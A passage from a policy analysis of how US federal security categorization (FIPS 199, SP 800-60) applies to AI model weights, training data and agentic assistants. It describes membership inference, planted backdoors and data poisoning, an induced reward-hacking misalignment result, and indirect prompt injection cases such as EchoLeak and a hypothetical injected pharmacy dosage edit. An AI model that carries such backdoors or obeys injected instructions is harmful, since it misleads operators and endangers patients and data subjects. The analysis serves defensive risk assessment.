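There is good evidence that training with LoRA reduces memorization. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost nothing from their fine-tuning text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a more sensitive attack, which tests whether someone who already has a piece of text can tell if it was in the training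 set. For a disability program, revealing this could be harmful in itself, because being in the set means having filed a claim.

Their attack looks at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. For each one it calculates how far fine-tuning moved the probability of the correct token:

δ = log p(fine-tuned model) − log p(base model)

The score is the sum of the upward moves divided by the sum of the downward moves, and a high score suggests that the text was in the training set. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on news articles and set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of texts from outside the training set. The attack then detected 99.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and 17.6% after LoRA. LoRA greatly reduced detection, but the rate was still well above the 1% expected from random guessing. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He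 and colleagues, 2025) also found that attacks could identify training texts from models trained with LoRA, and that they worked better when the attacker could compare the model with its public base model. FIPS 199 has no level between low and moderate to reflect the reduced risk, so the adapter stays at moderate.

The analyst should apply the inheritance rule only to confidentiality. The claim files are moderate for availability because the agency needs them to pay people, but if it loses the weights, it still has the files and can retrain the model while officers write the letters themselves. The integrity rating should reflect how much officers rely on the letters. That reliance also makes the base model moderate for integrity, because tampering with it would affect every letter.

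As with the benefits chatbot, the prompts already determine the system's rating, so the weights matter more in a repository that holds only models. A repository with only the base model would be rated low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, which selects the moderate baseline. Adding the adapter raises confidentiality to moderate without changing the baseline, but the agency can then no longer switch to weaker versions of controls that serve only confidentiality.

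Those controls mainly protect the weights file. Least privilege (AC-6) can stop most employees from copying the weights, but it does much less to stop a claims officer who is allowed to use the model from asking it about a neighbor. A claims database can limit each officer to assigned cases, but the weights blend all 40,000 files and offer no way to enforce such a limit. Furukawa and Oprea's attack needs token probabilities, so hiding them from users would help, but a moderate rating does not by itself require the agency to do that. The agency could also leave the base model unchanged and have it retrieve claim files when needed. Ordinary permissions would then limit which files it could retrieve for each officer.

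### Partial memorization

Under the inheritance rule, an agency rates the weights as though all 40,000 files were recoverable. The real number is probably far smaller, but the agency would struggle to show which files are safe. A model that memorizes little on average can still have memorized a few records completely, as happened with the books. The agency also cannot assume that only frequently repeated details are at risk. In the hospital reports, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it.

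A reassuring test result also goes out of date as extraction methods improve. Given only a name, Furukawa and Oprea's new search method recovered 15.7% of cities from the same fine-tuned model, while the best standard method recovered 8.6%. A thief can keep a stolen copy until better methods appear. If the training data had been a list of undercover officers, one recoverable name could get someone killed, so the weights should stay categorized as high even if nearly everything else is unrecoverable.

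Tools that remove personal details before training can miss many of them and damage the model. When Furukawa and Oprea tried Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, it missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. On medical tasks that required personal details, only 64.3% of the model's responses were free of leftover placeholders such as "PERSON". The agency should rate the cleaned files by what is still in them and give the model's weights the same rating.

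The rule goes too far when the change to the model is tiny. If the agency uses the claim files only to set a single scaling factor that makes the model's confidence scores more accurate, the model would still count as sensitive, because Kressel and colleagues' wording covers a model that changes "through whatever process". But a single number cannot hold 40,000 addresses, so an analyst could safely leave the model's confidentiality rating unchanged.

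### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a more principled reason to lower the rating. It adds random noise during training and limits how much any one record can affect the weights. Formally, take two training sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results. A training method *M* is differentially private if

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

where δ is now a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing Maria Lopez's file can change the probability of any result by a factor of only about 1.1. An agency could reasonably argue that stealing such weights reveals almost nothing about her, and rate them low.

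In practice researchers often use a much larger ε. Szep and colleagues used 6 for the hospital reports, which allows a factor of about 400. The measured results were better than that factor implies. Averaged over several runs, their looser test found 273 different names with differential privacy instead of 1,081 without it, and the model's score on its medical task fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. But in a single comparison on a larger 8B model, differential privacy did not reduce exact completions (13 correct names, against 8 after ordinary fine-tuning). Furukawa and Oprea note that earlier work found models became substantially less useful at the settings needed to protect personal data.

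The guarantee also applies per record, and a claimant may have many records. If five documents in the training set concern Maria Lopez, the exponent for her becomes 5ε. FIPS 199 does not specify what value of ε would justify a lower rating. At ε = 6, the agency should keep the inherited rating.

### Deletion requests

If the agency deletes a file from its database at a claimant's request, the weights of a model already trained on that file do not change. The agency therefore has to base the weights' rating on all the files it used for training, including any it has since deleted. The same applies to every copy of the weights and every later model built from them.

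If the governing law does not specify how to destroy CUI, the Code of Federal Regulations directs agencies to use NIST's methods or methods approved for classified information. An agency can use these methods to destroy a whole weights file, but they do not help it remove one person's data from a file it wants to keep.

The reliable way to remove a deleted file's influence is to retrain the model without it, which takes much less computing if the agency used an adapter. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model's weights to suppress chosen information. Szep and colleagues applied it to 6,000 names from the hospital reports, then tested whether it also protected other names. It did not. Over several runs, the average was 1.4 exact completions after unlearning, compared with 0.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether unlearning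 works for the names it targets, so an agency that relies on it should test those names directly and keep the inherited rating.

### Low-rated records and valuable weights

The inheritance rule can also produce ratings that are too low. Suppose the agency trains a model on 500,000 customer service notes, each rated low. One note mentions a caller's town, another a hospital appointment, another a dispute with a landlord. The weights inherit a low rating because no single note is rated higher, although together the notes could reveal a lot about one person. In its 2024 draft revision of SP 800-60, NIST acknowledges that some types of information create privacy risks only in combination, and it lists aggregation among the factors to consider when rating a system. The agency can fix this by first rating the notes as a collection and letting the weights inherit that rating.

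A harder problem is that weights can be dangerous because of what the model can do. Imagine that an agency fine-tunes a model on published reports of software flaws, so that it can find similar flaws in government systems. All of the training data is public, and nobody's privacy is at stake. But a thief would get a working tool for finding ways into those systems. The same problem is much larger for the frontier models that commercial developers hold. The confidentiality rating has to cover both kinds of harm:

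confidentiality of weights = max(rating of the training collection, harm from a stolen working copy)

The letter-drafting model's confidentiality rating depends on its training data, because a thief could do little harm with its ability to write letters. For the flaw-finding model, the rating depends on the harm a stolen copy could cause, which could justify a high rating. An analyst who used only the inheritance rule would mark the flaw-finding model's file "not applicable" for confidentiality, like the public reports it was trained on.

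## A model altered or poisoned before use

The letter-drafting model began as a file that agency staff downloaded from the internet. Someone could have given it a hidden behavior before the download. Such a behavior is usually a backdoor. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then does what the attacker wants.

A health agency that receives thousands of reports of drug side effects might download an open-weight model to mark each report urgent or routine, with its doctors reading the urgent ones first. If the model has a backdoor triggered by the brand name of one drug, it marks every report about that drug as routine, and the drug stays on sale while patients die. The attacker doesn't need access to the agency's systems, because the people who file the reports type the trigger.

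### Three ways in

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, known as AI 100-2, gives each attack a name and a number. The entries that matter here come from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*:

| Route | What the attacker does | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Edits a model's weights, or builds a malicious model and offers it to others | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |
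| Training data | Plants examples that teach the behavior | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |
| File format or loader | Hides program code that runs when someone opens the file | No entry of its own; a passing mention under model poisoning |

Backdoor poisoning has a separate number, NISTAML.023, although it describes a result that an attacker can reach through either the weights or the data.

Changing the weights is easiest for an attacker who supplies the model. Many developers build on models from third parties, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training. The benefits agency therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on 40,000 claim files removed any backdoor from its model.

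An attacker can poison a model through its training data without access to the model itself. Publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the pages.

A model file can also carry malicious code. A file in pickle, a common Python format, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file, regardless of the model's weights. These instructions could copy the agency's records or give an intruder access. Formats such as Safetensors avoid this by storing only the weights and their labels.

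Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world. The cases they document are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. The evidence on planted backdoors in language models comes from experiments.

### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether large models are safer from poisoning than small ones. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models are safer, because even 0.1% of an enormous collection is more text than most attackers could plant. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

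They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable:

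perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times more clean text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so an agency running those benchmarks would not have detected the poisoning.

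The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a crude behavior, and teaching a model to misjudge reports about one drug might take more examples. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by current standards. Still, an analyst can no longer dismiss poisoning just because the developer's training set was huge.

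### Clean data can make it worse

Suppose the health agency buys extra training examples from a contractor. To check them, its team might fine-tune a trial model on those examples alone, find nothing odd, and then mix them with the agency's own data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed how this check can fail.

They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies were the poisoned examples. They contained only numbers, so a reviewer would have found no German in them. The clean examples were similar lists that the same model wrote for other users, without the German instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ordinary questions:

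| Training examples | German answers when the question mentioned Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 72.0% |
| 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean | 58.7% |
| Up to 100,000 poisoned, none clean | At most 4.0% |

In the runs with 5,000 poisoned examples, the models never answered in German when the question left Michael out.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link German to either one. It favors the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German link, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Their formula for the share of the behavior that carries over is

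L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to change. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. The formula does not explain everything: another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

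The effect also appeared with a more worrying behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, with a system prompt that invited the cheating. When they asked unrelated questions under that prompt, 6.7% of answers were misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile), up from 4.3% before training. Replacing 80% of the examples with clean ones left only 194 bad examples but raised the rate to 15.7%.

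This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But their fine-tuning sets always included as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples with it, so the model always had the contrasting examples it needed.

Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, on data they built, and nearly all the language model runs used LoRA. They did not test pretraining. In the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared when they removed the names from all the examples, so removing features that identify one source may help. The health agency couldn't do that with brand names, because the model needs them. The agency should test the model after training it on the full mixture, even if every batch looked harmless.

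### Authentic and harmful

The FIPS 199 definition of integrity, which covers authenticity as well as improper or unauthorized changes, handles some versions of the drug example much better than others:

| How the backdoor got there | Is it a loss of integrity? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters the weights on the agency's server | Yes |
| Someone uploads an edited copy under the developer's name | Yes, because the file is not authentic |
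| An intruder adds false reports to the agency's own training set | Yes for the training data, and arguably for the weights |
| The developer unknowingly trains on an attacker's web pages | Doubtful |
| The developer plants the backdoor on purpose | Probably not |

In the fourth case, the attacker wrote pages on their own site and the developer chose to collect them, so nobody changed a file without permission. The attack could still reasonably be called an improper modification of the model, because the developer never agreed to let an outsider shape the model's behavior. That reading doesn't cover the fifth case, where the developer approved everything and may have signed the file.

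A better argument is based on the agency's own records. When the model marks a dangerous report as routine, the attacker has caused a false entry in the agency's files. The agency never authorized that entry, no matter how the backdoor got into the model. An analyst who rates the model's outputs as a separate information type can therefore count the harm in all five cases.

The dispute does not change the integrity rating, because the worst case is the same either way. The analyst has to judge how bad an unauthorized change to the weights would be, and an intruder with access to the weights file could install the same backdoor.

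### A public file rated high

For the health agency, an illustrative rating might be:

| Item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model weights | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Side-effect reports | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Urgent or routine marks | Low | High | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Moderate** |

The weights are not confidential, and the agency can download them again if they are lost. Their integrity impact is high because hidden reports could lead to deaths. This rating depends on how much the doctors rely on the marks. If they read every report within a day anyway, a moderate rating would be easier to defend.

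A server that stores only the publicly downloadable weights would be rated low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability, which selects the high baseline. An analyst who reasons that a public file needs little protection would choose the low baseline, which omits SI-7, the control on detecting unauthorized changes.

### What the controls can detect

The high rating is correct, but the controls it brings mostly deal with files:

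| Control | Baselines | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, software and information integrity | Moderate, high | A file that has changed since someone recorded its correct state | Anything already in the file by then |
| SR-11, component authenticity | All three | A fake that someone passes off as another developer's model | A backdoor in the genuine model |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | All three | Harmful code in the file | Harmful behavior in the weights |
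| SR-4, provenance | None | Gaps in the record of where a model came from | Poison inside a properly recorded source |
| SR-6(1), testing and analysis of suppliers' products | None | Bad behavior that appears during the tests | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |

An agency can carry out several of these controls through model signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the procedure. The producer computes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any differ. The last check should come just before the model loads. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this in April 2025, which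 handles models of any format or size.

Signing models works well against impostors. In 2023, researchers made PoisonGPT by editing an open model to repeat a false claim, then uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. Google (2023) points out that such a model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. Signing helps only if the agency has decided in advance whose signatures to accept.

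Signing a model does much less against a backdoor that was there before the signature. Even perfectly secure infrastructure will train a model on poisoned documents if it is given them, so Google (2025) goes too far in writing that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing and checking at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". CoSAI is more careful and says that a signature does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It also warns that an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and so recommends signing as early as possible.

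Besides hashes, producers can sign provenance claims, which record the process and inputs that produced a model, and property claims, which might record a test score. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can similarly name the datasets, base models and software libraries. If investigators later find that a dataset was poisoned, the agency can look up which of its models used it. The list won't reveal the poisoning beforehand, and it is only as complete as the producer made it. An agency that wants either kind of record has to add SR-4 itself, even on a high-impact system.

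Malicious code has a simpler remedy. CoSAI gives the example of a deployment policy that rejects pickle files, which an agency can enforce without knowing how the model behaves.

To find a backdoor in a model's weights, agencies need to test the model's behavior, which is hard to do well. Vassilev and colleagues note that organizations may be unable to audit weights the way they can often audit source code. Most tools for finding backdoors were built for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, and one method requires training thousands of extra models. Theorists have described backdoors that no test could find, though nobody knows whether they are practical. Agencies should also test the exact version they will run. Many compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful after compression.

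The health agency can at least guess the trigger. An attacker who wants to hide a drug needs a trigger that appears in reports about it, most obviously the brand name. Staff could take a thousand old reports, swap in the name of each drug on the market and see whether the marks change. This test would miss a subtler trigger, such as a combination of symptoms.

Vassilev and colleagues also suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its outputs can do. The doctors could read a random 2% of the reports marked routine. If the backdoor hid 300 reports, the chance that none of them turned up in the sample would be

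0.98^300 ≈ 0.2%

The doctors would still have to recognize the pattern, since a model without a backdoor makes mistakes too. They could compare the error rates for each drug, which would work equally well whether the backdoor came from an intruder, a poisoned web page or the developer.

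## An assistant that follows instructions hidden in its inputs

In a prompt injection, text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Hash and signature checks can detect altered weights, but they don't detect prompt injection because it leaves the weights unchanged.

An attacker sometimes types the instructions into a chat window. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive in an email, file or web page that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for an agency's internal assistant, because the attacker doesn't need an account.

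### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their own email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, which in outline had three stages:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot.
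2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software pass them to the attacker's server.

The employee never had to click on anything. The attacker could have obtained whatever Copilot could read on that employee's behalf, which for a claims officer might be every claim file the officer is allowed to open. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers and its list of approved web domains.

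Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so EchoLeak shows what was possible in a widely used product, not that harm occurred. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot that worked only if the employee clicked a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another in ChatGPT's research tool, where the data left from the vendor's systems and might never have appeared in the victim's network logs.

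Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft rated the impact as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). These ratings resemble a FIPS 199 category, but they describe the flaw and are the same for every customer. A FIPS 199 category would distinguish an office that might have lost its canteen menus from one that might have lost the names of its informants.

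### Why the model mixes up instructions and documents

Before a model like Copilot's answers, the inference pipeline joins everything into one long sequence of tokens:

input = system prompt + employee's request + retrieved emails and files

The model then calculates its next-token probabilities from that whole input. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize the operator's instructions. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in an email, but nothing in the calculation prevents it, because the email has to influence the output for the model to summarize it.

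Many security specialists compare this to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

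*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing the two leads people to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary to enforce because it only predicts the next token. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

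The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. On this view, an agency should assume that some injections will work. A successful injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. If the agency can't accept that risk, the task may not suit a language model.

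Reddy and Gujral are more hopeful about separating the two kinds of text, and write that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. But the method they describe is to label outside text and tell the model not to obey commands in it. This works only if the model follows that instruction, which an attacker tries to prevent. David C lists labeling among the measures that make attacks harder without stopping them, and the 2026 test results fit that description better.

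### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran one large public test as a competition, with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, they had to make the model take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, they had to get the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

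Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers often would not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The results also cover only 2025 models. Gray Swan has repeated the competition since, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

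Newer models do better. Anthropic published results in summer 2026 from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. These figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026):

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
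| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

In a separate test of models using a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. With two extra safeguards, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other checks risky actions before the software carries them out.

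This is real progress, and an agency choosing a model should care about the tenfold gap between the best and worst rows. But email is cheap, and an attacker can send a lot of it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3%. The measured rate was 2.0%, so repeated attempts seem to help the attacker slightly less than independence predicts. For 500 emails, the same calculation gives 63%. The true figure is probably lower, but an agency can't assume it is close to zero.

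The perfect score with safeguards has limits too. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers also adapt, and Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which newly designed attacks easily got past defenses whose developers had reported a 0% attack success rate.

### Rating an assistant that can act

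Imagine the supply office of a federal hospital. Its assistant reads the office's mail, searches its purchasing files and can send messages to suppliers. The office holds no patient records. An analyst might rate the information like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' bids and contract files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Staff mail | Moderate | Low | Low |
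| Product notices and past orders | Low | Low | Low |
| Outgoing messages | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| System prompt and tool permissions | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The first row copies the ratings that NIST gives sensitive contract information in a FIPS 199 example. Staff mail contains personal details, which usually warrant a moderate confidentiality rating. The prompt and permissions get the same ratings as the most sensitive user information.

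SP 800-60 rates the integrity impact for email to outsiders as low in most cases, because an agency can usually correct the damage quickly. The rating is at least moderate where the damage could be serious, as with very large fraudulent transactions, and this may apply here because the office places orders by email. NIST also warns that an attacker with write access can use an agency's system as a proxy for attacks on others. An assistant following injected instructions could pass them on to a supplier's assistant in a message from a genuine hospital address.

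The system gets the moderate baseline because an EchoLeak-style attack could leak bids or place false orders, which would be serious but would not normally cause deaths.

Now the office adds one permission. Suppliers often write to say that a drug will arrive in a different strength, and staff are tired of retyping the change. They let the assistant update the hospital pharmacy's product list, which belongs to a separate system. The pharmacy uses the list to work out how much liquid to give a patient:

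volume = prescribed dose / listed strength

Suppose a vial contains 10 mg of a drug per milliliter, and an injected email makes the assistant list it as 1 mg per milliliter. For a 5 mg dose, the pharmacy calculates 5 milliliters instead of 0.5, and the patient gets 50 mg.

The office holds almost no new information. The strengths already appear in the product notices, and the new permission is one more line in a list that the analyst has rated moderate:

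| Rating | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new permission | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| After it, counting only the information held | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| After it, counting what the pharmacy does with the entry | Moderate | **High** | Low |

An analyst who works from an inventory of files will stop at the second row and miss the worst case, which comes from a program's access to someone else's database. FIPS 199 makes this mistake easy because it does not rate running programs.

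As with the backdoored drug-report model, the false entry is still an improper modification, because the hospital authorized the assistant only to record real changes in strength. (Guidance that NIST and two security agencies published in October 2026, according to National Law Review, defines uninstructed actions by an AI agent separately from cybersecurity incidents, and counts injected actions as instructed.)

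### Adjusting the rating under SP 800-60

A defender of the current method could reply that SP 800-60 already deals with this case. After taking the high-water mark, analysts must consider whether the system as a whole deserves a higher rating than any of its information types. The 2008 guide lists several reasons why it might:

| Factor | What it covers | How it applies to the supply assistant |
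|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Harmless items that become sensitive together | Years of orders could reveal shortages or security arrangements |
| Critical system functionality | Harm to connected systems, or to systems that depend on this one's information | The pharmacy calculates doses from the assistant's entries |
| Extenuating circumstances | Reasons other than the information, such as how many systems rely on this one | Other departments may start to depend on the assistant |
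| Interconnected systems | Shared infrastructure, which takes the highest rating of the systems it supports | One assistant service for the whole hospital would take the rating of the most critical department |

The reply is largely right. NIST gives the example of weather data, which may not itself be sensitive but becomes critical when air traffic controllers use it. The same is true of drug strengths in the pharmacy. An analyst who applies the critical functionality factor properly should reach the third row of the earlier table, which makes the whole system high-impact.

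Aggregation also matters more with an assistant than it did in 2008, when an attacker who broke into a mailbox had to search it for anything valuable. An attacker can now use an injection to make the model do the searching. An agency that lets an assistant search 10,000 low-rated documents at once should consider what a good summary of them would reveal.

But the adjustment depends on someone noticing that the system has changed. An administrator can add a tool permission in minutes, months after the analyst finished the categorization, without changing the inventory of files. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US and four allied governments advise organizations to introduce AI agents gradually and keep reassessing them. Permissions will therefore probably accumulate. An agency could close this gap with its own rule requiring a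 new rating whenever the assistant gains permission to change another system.

The guide also gives analysts little help in deciding how far to follow the connections. It tells them to consider every system to which access might indirectly lead. An assistant that can send email can indirectly reach almost any system through the people who read its messages, so applying the instruction literally would make nearly every assistant high-impact. A workable limit might be to count only the actions that another system carries out without a person checking them first. This would include the pharmacy update but not a message asking a pharmacist to make it.

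The difference between a limit on the assistant's function and a safeguard matters because NIST says that impact ratings should generally ignore measures that reduce the consequences of a compromise. The hospital therefore can't lower the integrity rating by buying a filter that stops 99% of injections, but it can by taking away the assistant's permission to make the change. A design in which the assistant only drafts the change and a pharmacist enters it could count as either. If the pharmacy's software refuses direct changes from the assistant, the assistant can fairly be said to lack the permission. If the assistant has only been told to wait for approval, an injected email could override that instruction, so the rating should stay high.

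SP 800-60's advice on sharing information between systems is also easier to apply to leaks than to tampering. In its example, a high-impact system sends information to a moderate-impact one, which should prompt both agencies to review their controls. That flow puts confidentiality at risk, but the risk to integrity comes from information moving the other way, from the less protected supply assistant into the pharmacy.

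### What the baselines add

The moderate baseline already contains the three controls that seem most relevant:

| Control | What it can do for the assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Keep the assistant out of mailboxes, files and tools it doesn't need | Misuse of the ones it does need |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Block messages and data going to unapproved places | Data leaving by an approved route |
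| SI-10, information input validation | Reject entries in the wrong format or outside a set range | An instruction in normal English |

Reddy and Gujral map the stages of EchoLeak to these controls and others. Microsoft's defenses served similar purposes, but the attack still worked, partly because the data left through a service Microsoft had approved.

Moving to the high baseline adds one enhancement to AC-4, on encrypted traffic, one to AC-6, on privileged commands sent over a network, and none to SI-10. It also adds AC-2(12), which monitors accounts for atypical use. This might catch an assistant that changed 40 drug strengths in an hour but would probably miss a single change. The correct rating therefore gives the hospital more controls but not much new protection against injection. The catalogue includes a control on injection prevention, SI-10(6), but no baseline includes it. NIST's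 explanation also relies on parameterized interfaces, which fix SQL injection but which language models lack.

Least privilege is the most useful of the three, but an agency can formally satisfy it without much benefit. Assistants often run with the permissions of the employee they serve, and an assessor may approve this because the assistant can do nothing the employee can't. But a stranger can then use the employee's access by emailing instructions that the assistant follows. David C endorses a stricter rule, under which a model processing text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. No supplier may edit the pharmacy's list, so under this rule the assistant couldn't edit it either after reading a supplier's email.

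An agency could write that rule into its AC-4 policy, because the control leaves the policy's details to the agency. The baseline doesn't require this, but NIST plans overlays for AI agents, listed in its *COSAiS Use Cases*, that could require it.

Monitoring might catch some attacks early. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, so failed tool calls can be a warning sign. In the Gray Swan competition, participants needed about 31 attempts for each success. But an attacker who can buy access to the same model can practice elsewhere and send only the version that works. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many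 other services. For the hospital, the quicker response would be to revoke the assistant's credentials for the pharmacy system.

The stricter privilege rule rules out what the hospital wanted, an assistant that could read a supplier's notice and update the list. One compromise is to limit the model to filling in two fields, a product code and a strength. An ordinary program then looks up the product in the manufacturer's official listing and rejects any strength that doesn't match. SI-10 is much more useful here, because the program has to check a number instead of deciding whether a paragraph of English is malicious. The email could still fool the model, but a false strength wouldn't reach the pharmacy unless the attacker had also corrupted the official listing.

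## Manipulated scores in equipment maintenance and hiring

The hospital's program could catch a false drug strength by looking up the real one, but many models produce scores that nobody can look up, such as how many flights an engine has left or how well an applicant would do a job.

In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) picked two workflows of this kind as test cases for its planned AI security guidance. One model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and issues work orders. The other reads resumes, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. NIST assumes for now that such systems are moderate-impact, but plans to revisit that assumption.

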